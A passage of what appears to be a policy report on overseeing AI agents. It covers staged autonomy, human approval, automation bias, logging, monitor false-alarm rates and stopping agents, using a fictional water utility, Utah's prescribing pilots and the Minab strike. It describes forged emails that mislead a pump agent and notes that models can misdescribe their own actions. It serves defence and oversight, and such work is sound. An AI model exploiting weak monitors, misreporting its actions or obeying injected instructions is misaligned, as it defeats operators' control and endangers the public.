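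An honest safety claim for the pump agent would therefore name the hazard, the equipment that prevents it and the conditions in which engineers tested that equipment. For example, the utility could claim that "with the agent in use, a single sensor fault will not make a tank overflow, as long as staff test the float switch every month". An outsider could try to disprove this claim, whereas "the agent is safe" is far too broad. The utility can make a separate, weaker claim about savings, with the model's version number and an expiry date attached.

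Assessors can show much less about an agent that suggests targets. They can show that it reads only approved sources and cannot fire anything. The quality of its suggestions depends on the model, the intelligence and the commander's judgement, and unlike the plant program, none of these can be tested in every situation. Today, a safety case could support at most an error rate measured in exercises, for one version of the model and for situations similar to the exercises. If the department is unwilling to publish such a figure, it could at least require one before commanders start to use the agent.

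## Extending an agent's autonomy in stages

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more freedom to act one step at a time, with set criteria for moving up or back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it, but leave the steps and criteria to each organisation. Utah has published steps and criteria for AI systems that issue prescriptions. In its newest pilot, the AI can prescribe acne creams without a doctor's prior approval after treating as few as 100 patients. That threshold is defensible for acne, but far too low for a task where one mistake could kill someone.

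### Six stages

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that runs IT services, recommends testing an agent on past data first, then giving it read-only access to live data, then letting it act under supervision, and only then allowing it a limited set of unsupervised actions. The table adds an advice-only stage and a final stage for wider scope.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Evidence it yields | Greatest harm possible | Step back when |
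|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The agent has passed its configuration review | Error rate on known cases, including rare ones | A leak of old records | Errors exceed the limit (back to redesign) |
| Shadow mode | Few errors in replay | Error rate on live data, which may be late or incomplete | A leak of live data | Errors exceed the limit, or a data source changes |
| Advice only | Few errors in shadow mode | Whether staff notice bad advice | Somebody follows bad advice | Staff miss too many errors |
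| Action after approval | Staff catch most errors | Whether the tools and the undo function work | Somebody approves the worst action the tools allow | An approved action does harm, or the model changes |
| Action within fixed bounds | Few bad proposals over a set period, and tested limits outside the model | Error rate with nobody checking beforehand | The worst action inside the bounds, repeated until somebody notices | The agent breaches a bound, or rejections rise |
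| Wider scope | A good record inside the old bounds, and a new risk assessment | Error rate on the new work | The worst action inside the new bounds | As above (back to the old bounds) |

In shadow mode, the agent works on live data, and staff record its output but do not act on it. Replay is quicker, but if the fictional water utility replays last year's records, the tank levels in them reflect last year's pumping. Engineers have to calculate the levels the agent's schedule would have produced, and the calculation may be wrong.

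The last stage is hard to reconcile with the allied guide, in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. However, the guide's conclusion recommends "beginning with" such tasks, which suggests that others may follow. On a cautious reading, an agent that performs well in trials can be given more low-risk tasks but not high-risk ones, because a good trial record doesn't make a high-risk task low-risk.

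### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Its best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the scale for self-driving cars. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

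Such labels are useful shorthand, but they don't match the six stages well. Replay and shadow mode fall outside the scale because nobody is using the agent's output yet. An approver deals only with failures and consequential actions, so a pump agent that needs a person's approval 96 times a day has not reached the approver level.

A scale also doesn't specify when an agent should move between levels. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes rules for this, under which an agent has a separate level for each skill and cannot promote itself. Promotion normally requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. This makes sense because an unnecessary demotion usually wastes some time, while a late one can lead to damage. But automatic demotion only works if something else can take over at once, as the utility's level controllers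 can.

### Changing access and autonomy separately

Access is what an agent can reach, and autonomy is what it may do there without asking. An agent that runs a single pump unsupervised has much more autonomy than one that can access every tank reading in the country but can only write reports. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers agents that manage software systems, sets access and autonomy separately. Its agent can read the live system freely but needs approval to change anything there, and cannot delete anything at all. It can change a development copy without asking.

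The allied guide recommends "progressively increasing access and autonomy" but does not say whether both can increase together. They should increase at separate times. Suppose the utility stops approving schedules on the same day that it connects the agent to a weather forecast, and bad proposals then rise from one a month to six. The forecast may be causing the agent's errors, or operators may previously have been correcting its inputs without recording it. Engineers can't tell which, so they have to undo both changes. If they had added the forecast a month earlier, they would have found any problem with it while operators were still approving every schedule.

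Utah has faced a similar choice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether an AI that renews prescriptions should need access to patients' existing health records. Whether a physician checks each renewal is a separate decision. If the state changed the AI's access and the physician checks at the same time, it would struggle to tell which one caused any change in the error rate.

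An agent's permitted autonomy can also stay well below its ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can carry out whole workflows on a company's data platform. The company lets it act only while a supervisor monitors it and approves consequential actions. As long as the model stays the same, the company can move the agent back to giving recommendations without reassessing what it can do.

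### The water utility's year

Suppose the utility sets all its thresholds before it starts on 11 January 2027. It counts a proposal as bad if the proposal would move a tank's level outside the range of 2.0 to 4.5 metres if nothing stopped it.

| Dates in 2027 | Stage | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–29 January | Replay of 2026 | At most 20 bad proposals in 35,040 | 4 |
| 1 February – 22 March | Shadow mode | At most 1 in 4,800 | 1 |
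| 23 March – 21 May | Advice only | Operators catch at least 36 of 40 planted errors | 37 |
| 24 May – 4 July | Action after approval | At most 3 in 8,640 (90 days) | Stopped after 42 days |
| 5–12 July | Replay with a new model | At most 20 in 35,040 | 61, then 6 after a fix |
| 13 July – 31 August | Shadow mode | At most 1 in 4,800 | 0 |
| 1 September – 29 November | Action after approval | At most 3 in 8,640 | 2 |
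| From 30 November | Action within fixed bounds | See below | |

The shadow-mode threshold comes from the utility's limit of one bad proposal in 1,000. One failure in 4,800 proposals is just enough to support that limit with 95% confidence, if proposals are independent. In the advice-only stage, the operator has to enter each schedule by hand, which is tedious but makes the operator look at every setting.

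On 5 July the supplier withdraws the old model. The safety case for the tanks still holds, but the evidence about the agent's error rate no longer applies. The utility returns control of the pumps to the level controllers and replays 2026 with the new model, which makes 61 bad proposals. The new model reads "pump 4 back Thursday" as midnight on Wednesday, so it schedules a pump that is still disassembled. Engineers add a time of day to the repair form, and the number of bad proposals falls to six.

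That six is too favourable, because the engineers tested the form on the same records they had used to fix it. The utility therefore repeats shadow mode in full on fresh data. It skips the advice-only stage, because the operators and their screens have not changed. The allied guide recommends keeping the means to return to a known good version. The utility could have avoided the interruption this way if the supplier had kept the old model available.

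From 30 November the agent can act without approval if the plant program forecasts that both tanks will stay between 2.5 and 4.0 metres and no more than one pump changes at a time. Every other schedule still goes to the operator. The agent automatically goes back to needing approval if any configuration file changes, or if the plant program rejects two schedules on the same day. An agent that makes one bad proposal in 5,000 would trigger the second rule by chance about once in 15 years. If a fault raised the rate to one in 100, the agent would probably trigger the rule within a week.

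In 2028 the utility might add a third tank. This would widen the agent's access, so the operator should go back to approving schedules for the new tank.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight, in which physicians first approve every prescription for 100 patients, then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and finally check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th patient.

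By the 3/n rule, 100 faultless cases give 95% confidence that at most about 3% of prescriptions are bad, and 500 lower that limit to 0.6%. That seems acceptable for this treatment because the AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, and an unsuitable one will mostly irritate the skin until the patient stops using it. Patients also have weekly check-ins and can reach a clinician at any hour.

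The AI can advance without a faultless record, though. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must agree with it at least 95% of the time. If they disagree in five of the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless, because two good dermatologists may prefer different creams. But the AI and the physician can also agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians made a related objection to an earlier Utah pilot, arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently.

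The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic prescribing. Only patients who have such a condition count towards this check. If ten of the first 100 do and the AI catches them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. The state requires these exclusions to follow fixed rules, so engineers can test them on thousands of invented patients. But they can't test for a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant, a problem similar to the utility's stuck sensor.

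A high-harm task would need far more evidence. Suppose an AI prescribes blood thinners, and regulators will accept one dangerous prescription in 10,000. Showing that the AI meets this limit would take 30,000 faultless cases, or 50 pilots of 600 patients each. A better approach is to require a physician's approval permanently, or to have ordinary software enforce a dose range in which even the worst choice is survivable.

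Utah sets a higher threshold in another pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over 250 cases that physicians review beforehand, then more than 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Nolla's threshold is lower, even though starting a treatment is usually riskier than renewing one. The likely reason is that a mistake with an antidepressant can do much more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

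The acne pilot's best feature is that it requires a return to full physician review after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach. The company must also tell the state within 24 hours. If the pilot misses a benchmark, it cannot advance to the next stage.

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state's answers describe weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. At 20 prescriptions a day, a new fault could affect 20 patients before a daily review and 140 before a weekly one. If five bad prescriptions go out in a month, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all of them.

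### Other staged rollouts

Published examples with numerical criteria are hard to find outside medicine. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* cites Narya, a Microsoft system for dealing with failing cloud servers. Narya could choose only from a limited set of responses, and its developers ran nine experiments in live use. It predates LLM agents, but the method carries over well to frequent, easily reversed tasks whose results a program can check. Such experiments are harder to run at a small utility with two tanks than at a cloud company with thousands of similar servers.

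The grid operator PJM introduced HyperQ in real application reviews, at what amounts to the advice-only stage. Its announcements don't describe a period in shadow mode, though it may have run private trials first. That omission is fairly small because HyperQ only flags documents.

The Pentagon went much faster with Agent Designer, which it offered to all 3 million personnel at launch. It could have started with one command, counted the errors in a few thousand drafts and then expanded. No stages or thresholds like Utah's seem to be public for Agent Network, which is meant to give commanders targeting options. Some secrecy is understandable, but the department could publish the number of exercises an agent must complete without revealing anything about its targets.

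### How staging fails

The most basic mistake is choosing the criteria after seeing the results. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, runs an AI that renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the programme's first five months, the first physician to review a proposed renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The AI would miss the acne pilot's 95% standard on the first measure but meet it on the second, so an agreement has to specify the measure as well as the number.

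Changing the system during a trial causes a similar problem. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, and Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be good for patients, but the 91% would then apply only to the earlier version of the system.

Utah also changed Doctronic's criteria during the pilot. Originally the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. This test is stricter, because 250 blood pressure renewals are little evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants. But an amendment could also loosen a test. Nolla's agreement at least requires every party to sign an amendment (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

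Repeating a failed trial until it succeeds has the same effect as moving the threshold. An agent that makes exactly one bad proposal in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through a 32-day trial without one. Over ten such trials, it has a 38% chance of doing so at least once. A utility that reports only the last trial would mislead its board, even if everything in the report is true.

Pressure to advance is harder to deal with. Nolla charges $4.99 a month, which probably won't pay for physicians to approve every prescription for long. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately and wrote that financial motives had overridden medical review. The state denied having any financial interest. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it refused to suspend the pilot because physicians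 were still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the first phase but did little to address the board's worry about what would follow. Seven months after the partnership began, the pressure had not yet moved the pilot past that phase.

In wartime, the pressure to extend an agent's autonomy comes from commanders and can be sincere. Deadlines such as the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models add to it, so the official who decides whether an agent moves to the next stage should not be the one who has to meet those deadlines.

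Even a long live trial may not include rare events such as burst mains. The utility could add these events to the replay and require approval whenever flow readings look unlike anything in the trial.

Finally, staff can get used to approving proposals without checking them during the advice-only stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at its approver level. An operator on an eight-hour shift sees 32 proposals. If one in 1,000 is bad, the operator will see a bad one about every 31 shifts, so an operator who approves everything will nearly always be right. A high agreement rate might then mean either that the agent is good or that operators aren't checking its proposals, and the utility would treat it as a reason to advance in both cases.

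Planted errors help to tell the two apart, and they are fairly safe at the utility because the level controllers can override a bad schedule. Reviewers can also record their own decisions on some cases before they see the agent's. Utah's acne pilot requires two independent physicians in its first stage, which will help most if neither sees the AI's choice before deciding.

### The cost of delay

Keeping an agent in shadow mode delays its benefits. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Utah has about 1% of the country's people, so its share of the deaths linked to that difficulty would be around 375 a year. If the AI prevented one in 100 of these, each year of delay would mean about four more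 deaths.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on the one-in-100 figure, which is only assumed. After about three months, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Checking safety first is reasonable, but without early figures on benefits, nobody can say what is lost by extending the first phase, and the company's estimate goes unchallenged.

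The utility can calculate what delay costs. If its pumps cost $400 a day to run and the agent would save 8%, 50 days of shadow mode costs $1,600 in lost savings. If a flood would cost $200,000, the trial breaks even if it reduces the chance of a flood by 0.8 percentage points. With float switches fitted, the chance may already be lower than that, in which case the utility could reasonably run a shorter trial and accept a weaker claim about the agent's error rate.

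Criteria can account for delay in other ways. A fixed end date prevents a trial from continuing just because nobody wants to decide. Staging each action separately lets the agent gain autonomy first over urgent and harmless actions, such as briefly blocking a single laptop.

An armed force that needs to deploy an agent sooner can shorten the trial and limit the agent to tasks where mistakes do less harm. Cutting a trial from 3,000 faultless cases to 300 raises the highest plausible error rate from 0.1% to 1%. The agent could then sort maintenance reports, where one mistake in 100 is a nuisance, but would not work on targets until it had completed the other 2,700 cases without a fault.

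## Human approval, monitoring and recovery in operation

A person who approves an agent's actions can catch its mistakes only if they have enough time, a separate source of information, and the skill and authority to refuse. In the Iran war of 2026, US forces used an AI-enabled targeting system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike hit a primary school. A person probably approved that strike, but apparently relied on the same outdated records as the software. Any approver will miss some mistakes, so operators also need to monitor their agents and practise stopping them and carrying on without them.

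### What makes approval a real check

Operator time is the easiest requirement to work out. At the fictional water utility, the duty operator at first must approve 32 pump schedules in an eight-hour shift. At three minutes each, that takes 96 minutes, which fits in the shift but is dull work. From 30 November 2027, the agent needs approval only for schedules outside its fixed bounds. If one schedule in ten falls outside them, the operator gets about three a shift and can spend ten minutes on each. People are also more likely to think hard about three unusual decisions than about 32 routine ones.

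An approver who sees only the agent's summary can check it for consistency but not accuracy. The operator's screen should therefore show the proposal beside the utility's own repair orders and live tank levels and pump states from the plant network. The operator also has to recognise a bad schedule, which is hard for someone who has never written one.

Operators must be able to refuse a schedule easily. An operator who has to justify each refusal to a manager will soon stop refusing, whereas a day of mistaken refusals costs little because the agent saves only about $32 a day. The system should also treat no response as a refusal. If a schedule goes ahead unless somebody objects within five minutes, an operator who is away checking a leaking pipe has in effect approved it.

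People, not the agent, must also decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider in their patching scenario.

One proposal is for several agents to jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person added when the stakes are high. Joint approval offers less protection if the agents run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake. A utility is better off with a plant program that enforces tank limits without anyone's approval.

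### Experiments on over-reliance

People often follow automated advice that they could have recognised as wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

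| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't measure how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so some of the drop may have another cause. The ten correct suggestions at the start are worryingly similar to a successful trial of an agent, which gives staff good reason to trust it.

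In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries on an identification task with a national security theme. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Over-trust appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not military officers, but the result suggests that short courses meant to build confidence in AI could raise trust before they improve judgement.

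A medical study offers some evidence for CISA's warning that people who rely on AI can lose their manual skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

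CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The utility could also switch the agent off for one day a month and have operators write the schedules. At $32 a day in lost savings, this would cost $384 a year. The days without the agent would keep the operators in practice and let the utility compare electricity costs with and without it.

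### The Maven system in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is a platform that Palantir built for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. Maven gathers data from many sources (179 in Central Command's version in 2024), and computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images with a yellow box. On one screen, a user can pick a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. LLM tools answer questions about the data and propose courses of action.

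Maven is an unusually well-documented case of people approving an AI system's recommendations at high speed, although only part of it is agentic. Much of it is computer vision and data integration.

According to CSIS, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours was a tenfold increase on what had been possible before Maven. In earlier exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives evidence only on speed and staffing, not error rates.

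Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. Software that gathers the data could leave far more time to examine each target. It could also let the same staff handle many more targets, and the pace of the first day suggests that commanders used at least some of the saved time for this.

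In some other uses, speed is purely a benefit. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that AI cut the time needed to pass threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Holding each warning for approval would make little sense, because a false warning may send a crew on a detour, while a late one could kill them.

### The Minab school strike

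On 28 February, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go up to about 180.

Published accounts agree that the military's information was out of date. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of the base. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they did not yet know why the military had used old information or who had failed to verify it.

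The accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists for missing both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images, and a simple internet search would have found the school. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share the data.

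In October, Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the site for attack while military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

The two versions can both be true if an old human error stayed in a database, software that read the database recommended the site, and people approved it because they assumed somebody had checked. Bloomberg's report is the better evidence of over-reliance, because its sources had inside knowledge of the review and spoke months after Albergotti's. But they are anonymous, and some may prefer to blame the software. Nobody outside the inquiry can yet tell whether staff would have caught the error without Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays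 Major Role in the War on Iran*, also calls AI's part in the strike unclear.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but human approval offers little protection if that person had only the same wrong record as the software. The water utility's stuck sensor creates the same problem.

A separate team with its own sources might have noticed the school. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). Its sources said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

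Software could do some of the work of preventing civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for tools that do this and so don't get them. Such a tool could search public records for a school or clinic at every proposed target. If it flagged 50 targets out of 1,000, a person could spend half an hour checking each one, or 25 hours in total.

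The official findings would help to settle the argument, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to a need to look further into failures that went back years. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to wait until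 after the midterm elections on 3 November.

Every other command that uses Maven needs to know whether its target lists contain records as old as this one, though some details may have to stay secret.

### How much time reviewers had

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which sounds far too fast for careful review. The number of reviewers matters as much as the pace, though:

**reviewers at work = targets per day × minutes per review ÷ 1,440**

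If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours takes about seven people at any one time, working without pause, or 21 across three eight-hour shifts. If two people each spend half an hour on every target, it takes about 42 people at any one time.

This does not show how the reviews were done. Albergotti's sources say the military chooses fixed targets like the Minab compound in advance, and people normally review them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Many of the first day's reviews could therefore have taken place before the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. The average pace also fell later, to about 342 targets a day over 38 days (13,000 in total).

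The calculation suggests that careful review was feasible. If reviewers were rushed, Central Command could have added a few dozen people or struck more slowly. But a reviewer would have learned no more from an hour with the outdated record than from a minute, whereas an internet search might have helped.

### What to log

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to log an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. They warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that an agent's tools may act outside the monitored area. The water utility could keep these logs.

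| Record | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each | The agent used a tank reading that was 40 minutes old |
| Versions of the model and other software | Bad schedules began on the night of an update |
| Tool calls | The agent wrote two schedule files for the same period |
| The agent's stated reasons | It wrote that pump 4 was under repair, then switched pump 4 on |
| Changes to permissions | Somebody gave the agent back its right to delete files |
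| Approvals, refusals and the time each took | One operator approves every schedule within four seconds |
| What the pumps and tanks did | Pump 2 was supposedly on, but no water flowed |

An agent's stated reasons are useful mainly when they conflict with another record, because a model can misdescribe its own behaviour. The allied guide recommends flagging such conflicts and using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with the system logs. At the utility, the flow meters are the most independent source because the agent cannot write to them.

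CISA and its partners also advise operators to define a "known good state" for the plant, so that staff can tell when something has drifted from it and needs repair. For example, if the six pumps together normally run for 40 to 55 hours a day, a total of 70 hours should prompt a check even if both tanks are within their limits.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. GenAI.mil would reach 100,000 a day if each of its 180,000 weekly sessions involved about four actions. Suppose also that a monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

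| | Actions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,010 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 84 hours, which is a full working day for more than ten people. Staff who find nothing wrong 99 times in a row will probably give the next alarm less attention. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators, can lead to further human error and may cause unnecessary shutdowns.

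Better detection would barely help, because a monitor that caught every harmful action would find only one more every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alarms from 1,000 a day to ten, and half of all alarms would then be real. Buyers should therefore ask about the false-alarm rate first.

Running a second monitor on the 1,010 flagged actions can also reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, about 20 alarms remain, half of them real. But two monitors that use the same model to read the same log will often be wrong about the same actions.

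The allied guide also suggests automatically pausing an agent or restricting its permissions when it behaves unusually. With a 1% false-alarm rate, this would interrupt the organisation's agents 1,000 times a day. Automatic pauses work better for precise signals that should almost never occur, such as an attempt to delete a log or use a forbidden tool.

The utility's agent makes only 96 proposals a day, so the same monitor would raise about one false alarm a day. That is manageable, but if one proposal in 5,000 is bad, there will still be about 50 false alarms for every real one. The utility could list these warnings for an engineer to review each week. An alarm should sound in the control room only when the plant program rejects a schedule or a float switch trips. The guide similarly tells organisations to prioritise cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action.

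### Stopping the agent and recovering

CISA and its partners treat incidents as inevitable. They tell operators to cover AI failures and attacks on AI systems in their existing incident plans, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

1. Stop the agent, including any copies and any other agents it has started.
2. Revoke its credentials, in case a copy is still running or an attacker has stolen a key. The services it uses must reject the old keys at once and not wait for them to expire.
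3. Return to conventional or manual control.
4. Preserve the evidence, including the agent's memory and the text it was working from, which a restart could erase.
5. Restore a known good version, and check its configuration before giving it any work.

OpenAI reported in November that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Other organisations could use this as a benchmark for the first step, although an agent that makes two tool calls a second could still make 70 in that time.

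The 35 seconds also exclude the time before somebody gives the order. In OpenAI's September incident, more than two hours passed between the first alert and the stop. A utility should therefore measure the time from the first harmful action to the end of its effects.

### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Stopping a research job usually wastes some computing time, but in OT the physical process continues after the software stops. If an agent is halted after opening a valve but before closing it, the valve stays open. Stopping the equipment as well can be worse, because shutting down six pumps together may send a pressure surge through the pipes, and a machine that loses its cooling pump may overheat.

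Engineers should choose a fail-safe state for each process in advance and use separate commands to stop the agent and the equipment. In most cases the conventional controller should take over first, with the agent cut off immediately afterwards. But if the agent is doing harm faster than staff can arrange a handover, for example because an attacker is using it to switch breakers on a power grid, cutting it off at once may be less dangerous than waiting. This problem rarely arises with an office agent that only handles files.

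How quickly an agent must be stopped also depends on the process it controls. At 0.6 metres an hour, the water in one of the utility's tanks rises about six millimetres in 35 seconds, so OpenAI's benchmark would be more than fast enough. A fault on a power grid can spread within seconds, before a 35-second halt takes effect, so automatic protection equipment has to work without waiting for anyone to stop the agent.

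The allied guide recommends "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. The utility could stop its agent from sending schedules and still let it forecast demand. But if the utility suspects an attack, it should disable the agent entirely, because the forecasts may be false too.

### An evening at the water utility

Suppose an attacker takes over a contractor's email account and uses it to report that three pumps are under repair. The agent acts on the emails and leaves the pumps off while evening demand lowers a tank's level by 0.4 metres an hour.

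| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17:30 | The tank is at 2.55 metres. The next schedule would take it to 2.45 metres, which is outside the agent's bounds, so the plant program asks the operator for approval |
| 17:33 | The operator finds no repair orders for the three pumps, sees that all of them are ready to run, and refuses |
| 17:34 | The operator turns a switch on the plant side. The plant program now ignores the agent, and the level controllers take over |
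| 17:35 | The operator orders the agent to stop. The system saves a copy of its memory and current text |
| 17:37 | The on-call engineer revokes the keys of the agent and of the model that reads emails |
| 17:38 | The tank reaches 2.5 metres. The controllers start pump 1, then pumps 2 and 3 a minute apart to avoid a pressure surge |
| 18:15 | The engineer copies the emails, repair forms and logs to a separate store |

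The approval worked here because the operator had information besides the agent's and enough time to use it. At that rate, the tank level would have taken more than 80 minutes to fall from 2.55 to 2.0 metres. If the operator had approved the schedule anyway, the level controllers would have overridden it before the tank level reached its lower limit.

The plant-side switch matters because a schedule the plant has already accepted can stay in force for up to 15 minutes after the agent is stopped. It also works if the office network is down or an attacker controls it.

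The utility has to delete the false forms, add a check against its own repair orders and rerun the script that tries all the forbidden actions. It should then return the agent to the stage where an operator approves every schedule. Restoring the previous version of the agent would not be enough, because the agent worked as its designers intended and the previous version would accept the same emails.

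The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend conducting the investigation with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), the counterpart of STPA for incidents that have already happened. Investigators ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time, and which part of the system should have prevented the harm. At the utility, they would ask why an email alone was enough to take a pump out of service. At Minab, they might ask why an analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, and why a record could stay on the list for years without anyone having to renew it.

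Falling back on manual work will be harder for users of Maven than for the utility, whose old controllers can run the pumps indefinitely. If about 20 people now do work that once needed over 2,000, they cannot match that pace by hand when the software fails or its data turn out to be wrong. A command would have to keep many more trained analysts in reserve or accept striking far fewer targets until it can trust the system again.

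## Contracts, rules and regulators that can require safeguards

Few laws mention AI agents, so a contract with the supplier is often the quickest way for an operator to make safeguards binding. Cyber security laws cover many operators of critical infrastructure, whatever software they run, but in the United States these laws are much stricter for electricity and nuclear power than for water. Most civilian rules do not apply to military agents. Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, but it covers model developers, not the organisations that deploy agents.

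### What a buyer can demand

CISA and its partners list six things that operators should demand from companies that sell OT products. The table applies them to the fictional water utility.

| Demand | What it would do for the utility |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of every AI feature | A new pump controller cannot arrive with AI that nobody asked for |
| A component list, and where each model runs | Staff can quickly find out whether a newly reported flaw affects them |
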